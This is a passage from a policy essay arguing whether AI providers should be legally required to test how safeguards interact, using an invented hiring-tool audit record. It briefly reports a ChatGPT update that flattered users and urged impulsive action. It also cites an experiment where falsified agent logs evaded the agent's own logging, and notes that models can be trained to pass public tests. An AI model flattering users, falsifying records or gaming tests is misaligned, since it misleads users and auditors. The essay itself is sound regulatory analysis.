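| A named duty-holder | Yes, the provider, although nobody inside the company has to sign |
| A defined object | Partly. It covers interactions between "requirements", and lawyers can disagree about which safeguards count |
| A criterion fixed beforehand | No. It doesn't say how much consideration is due or how large an interaction matters |
| Evidence another person can examine | Partly. The provider must document its decisions on trade-offs, but one sentence may be enough |
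| A consequence for failing | Yes, but authorities will struggle to prove a breach without a criterion |

Under a test from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, a law is too vague to audit against if two materially different accounts of the same facts could both count as properly prepared. Suppose two companies sell identical hiring tools. One files measurements of data leakage with and without its bias correction, and the other writes only that it expects the correction to have little effect on leakage. Both could claim to have given the interaction "due consideration", as Article 9(4) requires, so the article fails the test.

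In such cases, ICAEW suggests that the company write down how it has interpreted the law, so that the auditor can check its work against that interpretation as well. This would make Article 9(4) easier to audit, but each provider would be setting the standard it is audited against.

Asking the auditor for less assurance doesn't make a vague requirement checkable. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard for audits of non-financial information, distinguishes two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gives an opinion on the result. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only whether anything suggested a material error. According to ICAEW, criteria that are too vague for one level are also too vague for the other.

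### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 has most of these elements but not all. Since July 2023, employers that use automated hiring tools have had to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

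The law specifies a metric, the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. But *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the New York law sets no minimum. An employer whose tool selects women at half the rate of men can comply by publishing a ratio of 0.5.

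The rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Gerchick and colleagues examined 116 published audits and found that many tools could fall below 0.8 after accounting for applicants whose sex or race was missing from the data. Because employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether their tool is covered, *Null Compliance* (2024) concludes that the absence of an audit doesn't prove a violation.

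Enforcement was weak too. The city agency reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the New York State Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller blamed the agency for not using its own enforcement workbook or consulting the city's technology office. Better wording in the law wouldn't have fixed that, but a rule on interactions should avoid two gaps in New York's law by setting a pass mark and not letting the provider alone decide what the rule covers.

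### A model requirement

The following requirement is an illustration and doesn't come from any law or standard. It would require the provider of a high-risk AI system to name a responsible person and complete parts 1 to 6 before the system goes on sale.

1. Inventory: list every safeguard with its version, its target risk and the team that maintains it.
2. Risk table: for each safeguard and each material risk, state whether the safeguard should lower the risk, may raise it or should have no effect, and give a reason. Write "unknown" where nobody knows.
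3. Choice of tests: measure every material risk with all safeguards on, then with each one off. Also switch off together any two safeguards that share a component or have a known reason to conflict, if a conflict could cause serious harm. Add one more pair, chosen at random. If a safeguard can't be switched off, explain which substitute test takes its place.
4. Plan: before testing, fix the metrics, the test methods, the number of cases and a limit for each risk in the finished system. Also fix a margin for each risk, which is the largest increase that any one safeguard or tested pair may cause.
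5. Results: report every planned test with a 95% confidence interval, including how much each safeguard lowers its own target risk. A safeguard or pair passes only if the whole interval is below the margin.
6. Decisions: if a safeguard or pair doesn't pass, redesign it, replace it, compensate for the extra risk or restrict the system's use. Record the reasons and test again. Don't sell the system until the problem is solved.
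7. Retesting: when a safeguard, the model or its use changes, repeat the affected tests or show why the old results still apply.

A company unsure what belongs in the inventory can start from a public list. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?* describes a database of 831 measures in 23 subcategories, from content filters to whistleblower protection. Most won't apply to any one system, but the list makes it harder to overlook a safeguard that another department runs.

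Part 4 requires the company to write the plan before it sees the results, because otherwise it could choose a metric or a margin that makes them look acceptable. If it later decides a margin was wrong, it can write a new plan, but it must keep the old one in the file.

The pass rule in part 5 puts the burden of proof on the provider, because a small test produces a wide interval, which doesn't count as a pass. Under the more common rule, a safeguard fails only if it causes a statistically significant increase, so a provider could pass by testing too few cases to detect one.

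Part 7 needs some detail before an auditor can check it. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) proposes a checklist for a related question, whether two AI systems compared at the same time count as the same for regulatory purposes. If they do, the file should include the reasons, the evidence that carries over from one to the other, how long it remains valid, and what would trigger a new check. If they don't, the file should state where they differ, that the evidence doesn't carry over, and what has to happen next. A provider could keep the same kind of record when it compares a system before and after a change.

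### The record for the hiring system

The table shows how the company could complete its record for the hiring system described earlier, which has six safeguards. The numbers are invented and represent the company's expectations for four material risks. Explanations and logging are meant to reduce two other risks, unexplained and untraceable decisions, which the company covers in separate columns.

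| Safeguard | Unfair rejections | Data leakage | Doctored applications | Missed mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias correction | Target | Unknown | Unknown | No effect |
| Private training | May raise | Target | Unknown | No effect |
| Robustness training | Unknown | May raise | Target | No effect |
| Explanations | No effect | May raise | May raise | May raise |
| Logging | No effect | May raise | No effect | No effect |
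| Human review | Should lower | No effect | Should lower | Target |

The company then writes its plan and signs it a week before testing. The last column of the next table, which it fills in later, shows that the finished system is within all four limits.

| Risk | Metric | Margin for one safeguard or pair | Limit for the system | Finished system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair rejections | Pairs of applications, identical except for signs of sex or ethnicity, that get different results | 1 point | 5% | 3% |
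| Data leakage | Attempts to extract personal data that succeed | 1 point | 10% | 7% |
| Doctored applications | Applications worded to fool the model that it shortlists | 2 points | 8% | 6% |
| Missed mistakes | Planted wrong rejections that reviewers don't correct | 5 points | 40% | 30% |

For the first three risks, the company runs the same 4,000 cases in every configuration. For missed mistakes, it plants 290 wrong rejections among applications with explanations and 290 among applications without them. Four of the results are:

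| Safeguard and risk | With it | Without it | Change in points (95% interval) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private training, unfair rejections | 3.0% | 2.5% | +0.5 (0.1 to 0.9) | Passes |
| Robustness training, data leakage | 7.0% | 7.0% | 0 (−0.4 to 0.4) | Passes |
| Bias correction, data leakage | 7.0% | 5.0% | +2.0 (1.4 to 2.6) | Exceeds the margin |
| Explanations, missed mistakes | 30% | 20% | +10 (3 to 17) | Inconclusive |

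Private training clearly makes unfair rejections slightly more common, but it passes because the increase is smaller than the company's margin. The intervals account for chance in the choice of cases but not for differences between separately trained models, so an auditor should ask how many copies of each version the company trained. If the company retrained only the versions that failed, it gave them another chance to pass without checking whether the others had passed by luck.

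#### The bias correction

The bias correction exceeds its margin even though leakage in the finished system is well below the limit. The company had written "unknown" in the risk table, so the table contained no warning either.

The company next switches off both the bias correction and private training and runs a larger test. Leakage is 20%, the same as with only private training off, so the bias correction must be weakening private training. The engineers find in the code that the correction copies applications from small groups several times so that the model learns more from them. Private training limits the influence of each copy separately, so the copies of one application can together exceed that limit.

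Leakage without the bias correction was 5%, so with the one-point margin it may rise to 6%. The company considers four options:

| Option | What the company changes | Data leakage | Unfair rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesign | Private training treats all copies of one application as a single record | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Replace | A different bias correction copies no applications | 5.1% | 5.6% |
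| Compensate | The system caps how many applications each user can submit | 5.7% | 3.0% |
| Restrict use | Only the employer's own recruiters can submit applications and see scores | 7.0%, but fewer people can try | 3.0% |

Replacing the correction fixes the leak but pushes unfair rejections above their 5% limit. The cap on submissions looks good enough, but the interval for the increase runs from 0.2 to 1.2 points, so the cap doesn't pass without a larger test. An attacker could also get around it by opening several accounts. Restricting use would reduce the number of attackers, but a dishonest recruiter could still extract data as easily as before.

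The company chooses the redesign, which raises leakage by 0.4 points (0.0 to 0.8). The redesign changes how the model trains, so the company must also repeat the other tests this could affect, including those on robustness training.

#### The explanations

The explanations may make reviewers miss more mistakes, but the study was too small to settle whether the increase exceeds five points. It was also badly planned, because even if explanations had no effect, 290 planted mistakes in each half would have given an interval of about ±6.5 points, too wide to pass with a margin of five. An auditor who read the plan could have pointed this out before the reviewers spent nearly 500 hours on the study.

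The company stops showing explanations to reviewers instead of paying for a larger study, and gives them only to applicants who ask why they were rejected. This removes the suspected cause, and an auditor can confirm the change by looking at the reviewers' screens. The company has to check that reviewers still understand the system well enough to oversee it, as Article 14 of the AI Act requires.

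### What the auditor does with the record

Lam and colleagues describe two ways to audit an AI system. The auditor can test it directly, which makes rubber-stamping less likely, or check the quality of tests the company has already run. Lam and colleagues prefer the second approach, partly because auditors may not judge their own testing impartially. For interaction tests, combining the two seems best. The auditor could read the whole record, then choose three or four comparisons and watch the company run them again.

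The auditor also has to consider what the company left out. Suppose it tried five ways of extracting data and reported only the least successful. Every number in the record could still be correct, and a digital signature would prove only that nobody had altered the record later. Zhao cites an experiment on AI agents in which researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in logs. A tamper-evident log kept by the agent's own software revealed none of them, but a log kept outside that software revealed all 28. A company could similarly give its test plan to an outside party before testing and have a separate team log every run.

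Zhao recommends that auditors call a claim undecidable if a necessary record is missing, and name the record that would have settled it. If the hiring company lost its results for the system without private training, the auditor couldn't tell whether private training works. Under the model requirement, the company would have to run that test again before selling the system.

### Three strengths of rule

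Under the model requirement, the risk of a serious conflict determines which pairs of safeguards the provider tests. A weaker rule would require only a documented review covering the inventory, the risk table and the reasons, while a stronger one would require tests of every pair.

| Rule | What an auditor could establish | How a provider could comply only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Documented review | Somebody considered every safeguard and risk, and the reasons agree with the design documents | Write "no effect expected" in every cell |
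| Testing triggered by risk | The plan came before the results, the measured increases are within their margins, and the provider followed the rule for choosing pairs | Call every possible conflict minor, set wide margins or use weak attacks |
| Testing of all pairs | How every pair behaves in the finished system, under the conditions tested | Run every pair with weak attacks, or merge several safeguards into one to reduce the number of pairs |

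A documented review takes little work and would catch conflicts that are visible in the design, such as the one between zero data retention and a search of stored prompts. But an auditor who doesn't know the technology well can't tell a careful "no effect expected" from a careless one. The auditor can make empty answers harder to give by asking for the evidence behind a few cells. In the hiring record, nobody could have supplied evidence that the bias correction was harmless.

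Risk-triggered testing gives the auditor numbers to check, but the provider still makes several judgements that affect them. The random pair in the model requirement partly guards against a provider that calls every conflict minor. Wide margins are harder to prevent in a general rule, but a standard for hiring tools could set a maximum margin for each risk.

If the provider has to test all pairs, the auditor doesn't have to judge whether it chose the right ones. But the number of configurations grows quickly. Testing each safeguard alone and every pair takes 22 configurations in a system with six safeguards and 211 in a system with 20. Much of that effort would go to pairs that couldn't plausibly affect each other, such as robustness training and logging. Even then, the provider could miss a conflict among three safeguards.

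### Where each rule would fit

#### A harmonised standard

Risk-triggered testing is the best fit for a harmonised standard. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, says that a document containing only recommendations can't give a presumption of conformity. It says providers should use tests with suitable metrics and thresholds to show that their safeguards work. It also warns against too many requirements, especially abstract ones, which is a reason not to require tests of every pair of safeguards.

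Most of the model requirement could fit into existing parts of CEN-CENELEC's May draft of the risk management standard. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, and it defines the test plan as a written part of the risk management file. The drafters could add margins to those criteria and a list of configurations to the plan. They could take the duty to look for new and increased risks from clause 7.5 of ISO 14971, the medical-device standard.

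The European Commission also asked for conformity assessment standards that cover both self-assessment by providers and assessment by outsiders. A provider that assesses itself may have no auditor until something goes wrong, so the record has to make sense to an inspector who reads it years later.

#### Commission guidelines

The Commission could explain in guidelines what it regards as the minimum for "due consideration". A documented review would be a suitable minimum, because guidelines can interpret the Act but can't add a duty to it. The Commission could also include a blank risk table and state when it would expect a provider to have test results, for example when published research has found a conflict between two methods the provider uses. A company could still argue in court that the Act requires less.

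#### A NIST profile

A NIST profile could recommend the review to every organisation and testing to those with more serious risks. The profile would be voluntary, but it could give companies a common format. NIST's draft guidance on public AI documentation covers only datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work, as Zhao points out. It therefore has no separate field for a content filter or a human approval step outside the model. But the draft lets profiles add fields, so NIST could add one for the combinations of safeguards a developer has tested.

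#### A procurement contract

A buyer can require more than any of these documents do, including tests of every pair of safeguards if the system is small. ICAEW notes that a contract can supply the criteria for an audit, and the parties don't have to publish them. A city that buys the hiring tool could add the model requirement to its contract, fill in its own limits and margins, and withhold payment until the system passes.

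Zhao advises buyers to ask who writes each record and whether they, or an auditor they appoint, can obtain it. For interaction tests, buyers should also ask for a test environment where their auditor can switch off individual safeguards. A large city may get this, but a small employer will usually have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

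## Should interaction testing be a legal duty?

The best argument against a legal duty is that a developer can catch harmful interactions without looking for them, by testing the finished system against every risk with every safeguard on. If a bias correction has weakened a privacy filter, the leakage test will show that the system leaks more data. The developer can then see that the system isn't ready for sale, even without knowing the cause.

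Nobody seems to have argued in print for or against a legal duty to test how safeguards interact. Most objections to such a duty come from wider disputes about AI rules or from the limits of the experiments. Some leading developers already test whole systems, so voluntary testing is a real alternative to a legal duty.

### Testing the finished system

In a 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop the most advanced AI models, says its members test each safeguard alone to find its weaknesses. They also test safeguards together, because parts that work correctly alone can create new weaknesses in combination. The testers may be in-house teams, outside specialists or members of the public who are rewarded for reporting flaws. Many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect a real attacker to have, to avoid underestimating the risk.

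The practice is too narrow to support the objection. The Forum covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous autonomous behaviour, but not bias or leaks of personal data. The Forum also often writes that developers "may" use a method, so the report doesn't show how many do.

Even a thorough test of the whole system may not show which part to fix. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes that reached different users on different dates, so together they looked like a general decline. One change was an instruction to keep answers short, which had passed several weeks of tests. Engineers later removed lines from the model's instructions to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of evaluations.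 One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic immediately withdrew the instruction.

This was a leave-one-out test, and it found the cause. But the engineers had also added new evaluations, and the old ones might have missed the drop even with the line removed. The case also concerned code quality, not safety.

A test of the whole system also doesn't show what will happen if one safeguard fails. Suppose 40% of attempts to extract personal data from a chatbot succeed when it has no safeguards. A privacy filter and a check on suspicious accounts each stop three-quarters of the attempts that reach them, so with both in place 2.5% succeed. The company then retrains the model to reduce bias, which makes the filter useless. The success rate rises to 10%, but the system still passes because the company's limit is 12%. An attacker who gets around the account check will now succeed 40% of the time,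 when the company expects 10%. Testing the system with the account check switched off would have revealed this.

If the company later decided to remove the account check, it could find the problem by retesting the whole system before the update. But attackers could get past the check at any time, so a company that relies on several layers of protection needs to know how much each one would stop without the others.

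Neither kind of test can find a risk that nobody measures. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made ChatGPT flatter users, encourage their anger and urge them to act impulsively. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the training signal that had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI also evaluated the combined model. The results generally looked good, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery. It released the update and began withdrawing it within days.

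A leave-one-out test with the same measures would probably have missed the flattery too. OpenAI already had researchers working on related problems, so a review of the risks each change might raise could have helped, but such a review requires no experiment.

The reply to the first objection therefore only partly succeeds. A strong test of the whole system against all material risks gives the most useful evidence of whether the system is safe enough to sell today. Removing safeguards one at a time is worth the extra work when a result is close to its limit, when a risk has risen for no known reason, or when the failure of one safeguard could cause serious harm. This supports a somewhat narrower duty than the model requirement, which makes the provider switch off every safeguard in turn.

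### The cost to small firms

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments mostly postponed its requirements. Anyone who agrees will be reluctant to add another test. In a trade news article, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, Mills (2026) reports a European Commission estimate that compliance will cost between €23,850 and €40,400 per system. The estimate covers systems that already follow product-safety and quality rules, and others will cost more. Mills adds that the cost is largely the same for companies of any size, so it burdens small firms most.

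Interaction tests could add a little or a lot to the cost of complying with the Act. The invented hiring company needed 28,000 automated test cases for its leave-one-out test. At an assumed one cent each, they would cost €280, plus the cost of training three extra versions of the model. The company's study of human reviewers took nearly 500 hours, which would cost about €19,000 at an assumed €40 an hour. That is almost half of Mills's higher figure for everything the Act requires.

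A rule can avoid some of this expense by letting a provider remove the cause of a suspected conflict instead of measuring the conflict, as the hiring company did when it stopped showing explanations to reviewers. It can also shift more of the work to model suppliers, because one supplier can spread the cost of a test over many customers.

A duty to test every new safeguard also makes safeguards more expensive, and a company might decide to do without one. The obvious remedy is to require the same tests for any change that could affect a material risk. The changes that caused trouble at OpenAI and Anthropic were meant to make the products more helpful or less wordy, so a rule about safeguards alone would have missed them.

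### Are the measurements good enough?

Measures of AI risk are still crude. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic scores don't fully capture real-world harm. A law that requires numbers could therefore give weak numbers more authority than they deserve.

Comparing two versions of a system avoids part of this problem, because some errors affect both versions equally. Suppose a detector catches only 80% of leaks. If real leakage rises from 5% to 7%, the measured rate will rise from 4% to 5.6%, which is too small an increase but in the right direction. But if a safeguard changes the wording of the model's answers so that the detector catches only half the leaks in the second version, the measured rate will fall from 4% to 3.5% even though real leakage rose. Someone has to read a sample of answers from both versions to check for this.

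The objection applies equally to tests of the finished system, which use the same measures. It's a good reason to delay strict numerical limits, but a weak reason not to measure at all.

Another objection is that results from one model often don't hold for another. A duty would therefore have to require new tests whenever a provider changes its model, which adds to the cost. Published results can still help a provider decide what to test first.

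Privacy, fairness and physical harm also have no common scale. Meng and colleagues warn against comparing their scores for different risks. Setting a separate limit for each risk only partly avoids the problem. The hiring company's margins, one percentage point for data leakage and five for missed mistakes, still imply a view of how much each harm matters, even if nobody at the company discussed it. It would be better to make that choice through a regulator or a sector standard, because the people at risk could then take part.

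An average can also hide harm to a small group. For example, a safeguard might lower the overall rate of wrongful rejections by one percentage point but raise it by ten points for a small ethnic group. A test therefore has to report separate results for the groups that a safeguard could plausibly harm, which requires more cases and sometimes sensitive data.

### Paperwork and secrecy

Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, give the best evidence on how companies experience the AI Act's burdens. They held 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups in September and October 2025. Companies consistently named documentation as one of the heaviest duties. The forklift maker Jungheinrich complained of "20 or 50 required documents" that it would have to keep up to date. The online bank N26 estimated that the Act's conformity assessment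 overlaps by about 90% with German banking rules it already follows.

The sample was small, the German AI Association supported the study, and companies have an interest in describing rules as burdensome. The interviews also took place before the 2026 amendments. Still, the complaint about duplicate records is specific and believable. Under a duty to test interactions, providers should be able to use their existing test logs and keep one record for several laws.

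The objection that a legal duty would create paperwork applies more strongly to a duty to review than to a duty to test, because anyone can fill in a table of expected interactions without running the system. Some companies find the work useful in itself. Maria Zerhusen of Empion, a human resources company, told Hacker and colleagues that her company had always treated documentation as part of good engineering. Anthropic says it will keep testing the effect of each line in Claude Code's instructions, although no law requires this.

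Test results could also help attackers. The Frontier Model Forum warns that shared information about risks must not become a roadmap for malicious actors. According to Meng and colleagues, if a safety method makes a model refuse dangerous requests but leak more private data, an attacker can go after the data instead.

The law could require testing without requiring providers to publish the full results. A provider could show these to an authority or an auditor and give the public only a summary, but journalists and researchers then couldn't check the results. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, already doubts that the Act's transparency rules will help much, since so little of the information is public. A reasonable compromise would be to publish details once the provider has fixed a problem, as security researchers often do with software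 flaws.

### The case for a duty

A rule that covers only one risk can reward a company for making its product worse. Suppose a city requires employers to publish a measure of bias in their hiring tools. One tool selects women at 75% of the rate for men and leaks personal data in 5% of attempts. Its maker adds a bias correction, which raises the selection figure to 85% but also raises leakage to 12%. The published result has improved, and a competitor that refused to accept the extra leakage now looks worse. Meng and colleagues see a similar danger inside companies, where a developer may believe a model is safer because the one risk they were working on has fallen.

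This is a strong argument for measuring non-target risks. But a test of the finished system would also detect the extra leakage, so the argument doesn't by itself justify tests that remove safeguards one at a time.

Researchers may also overlook conflicts because they work in separate fields. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety. AI ethics studies harms such as discrimination, while AI safety deals more with misuse and loss of control. The researchers used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined ideas from both, and they classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. None of the 59 papers that did most to connect the fields dealt with robustness against attacks, while about 20% of the disengaged papers did. Some of the best-documented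 conflicts with privacy involve robustness.

They call for systematic studies of how safeguards from the two fields interact and who bears the resulting harm. One of their examples is a finding that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups. Another is a mathematical proof that making a model both robust and private is harder than achieving either goal alone.

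The 95.4% figure calls for some caution because the model's scores at first agreed only moderately with the researchers' scores, and agreement improved after the researchers changed some of theirs in response to the model's explanations. Most papers in any field ignore neighbouring fields, so it's unclear how unusual this gap is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also ask for research, not a law. Still, their results suggest that companies can't expect to find every conflict in the academic literature, which gives them more reason to test for themselves.

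Usually only the provider of a closed commercial system can run the necessary tests. Outsiders can do more when a developer publishes the model. The Forum also says a developer might give safety researchers a version with less refusal training, but the developer decides who gets it.

Providers don't always have a strong incentive to use this ability. Programmers noticed when Claude Code became worse, and they complained until Anthropic found the causes. A person whose email address leaks from a model will probably never find out, and may not be a customer. Companies are therefore likely to test for interactions that annoy their users and neglect those that harm other people. This is the best reason for a legal duty, because neither competition nor better advice would correct this neglect.

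### Duty, guidance, safe harbour or shared tests?

A legal duty is only one way to get more testing. An authority could instead publish guidance or offer a safe harbour, which protects a company from some penalties if it has taken specified steps. A government could also pay for tests that everyone can use.

| Instrument | Who would test more | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Every provider it covers, if authorities enforce it | Costs fall on systems with little to find |
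| Guidance | Providers that already want to test | Others can ignore it |
| Safe harbour | Providers that fear penalties or lawsuits | May protect a company that ran weak tests |
| Publicly funded tests | Providers that lack tools or expertise | Nobody has to use them |

A legal duty that no one enforces can hurt careful companies. Zerhusen told Hacker and colleagues that firms that take the AI Act seriously are at a disadvantage, because others ignore it while no authority can enforce it. The same would happen with interaction tests if authorities never asked to see them.

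Expert opinion gives some support to mandatory outside checks. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 measures. Depending on the type of risk, 62% to 87% agreed that independent audits before release would reduce it, and 63% to 83% said the same of outside reviews of how companies test for dangerous capabilities. But the survey asked the experts to assume that the law required each measure and that competent regulators oversaw it. Only about 8% of the experts worked in industry. None of the eight measures the paper recommends as priorities is specifically a test of how safeguards affect one another.

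Guidance is the quickest instrument to produce and the easiest to correct as measurements improve. Companies in Hacker and colleagues' study asked for clear guidance, standards, support for small firms and regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out systems under an authority's supervision. Guidance would help the hiring company choose its tests, but it would do little about a provider that prefers not to know whether its safeguards interfere with each other.

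One reason a company might avoid interaction testing is that a record of any conflict it finds could later be used against it in court. A safe harbour would remove this reason by protecting providers that test properly, report the conflicts they find and fix them. It should not cover harm from a conflict that the provider knew about and did not fix. An authority would also have to define a proper test, so a safe harbour needs criteria almost as precise as those for a legal duty.

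Public funding for shared testing tools would help small firms most. A common set of attacks, test cases and software would save each company from building its own, and specialists could keep it up to date. Waheed and colleagues' Amulet library shows what such a tool might look like. But developers can train their models to pass tests if every case is public, so the organisation that runs the tests would have to keep some cases secret and replace them regularly.

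Shared tests and a legal duty work better together than alone, because shared tests make the duty less expensive to meet and the duty gives companies a reason to use them. A duty to test the whole system against non-target risks already seems justified for systems that could seriously harm people who aren't customers. The case for a general duty to test systems by removing safeguards one at a time is weaker, because nobody has published figures on how often this reveals a serious problem that a good test of the whole system had missed.

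An authority could find out in a sandbox by asking 50 providers to run both kinds of test and counting how often the leave-one-out results changed a decision about a safeguard. If that never happened, the authority could be reasonably confident that it would happen in fewer than about 6% of similar systems, and could limit the duty to the riskiest systems. If it happened in ten of the 50, the extra tests would be much easier to justify.
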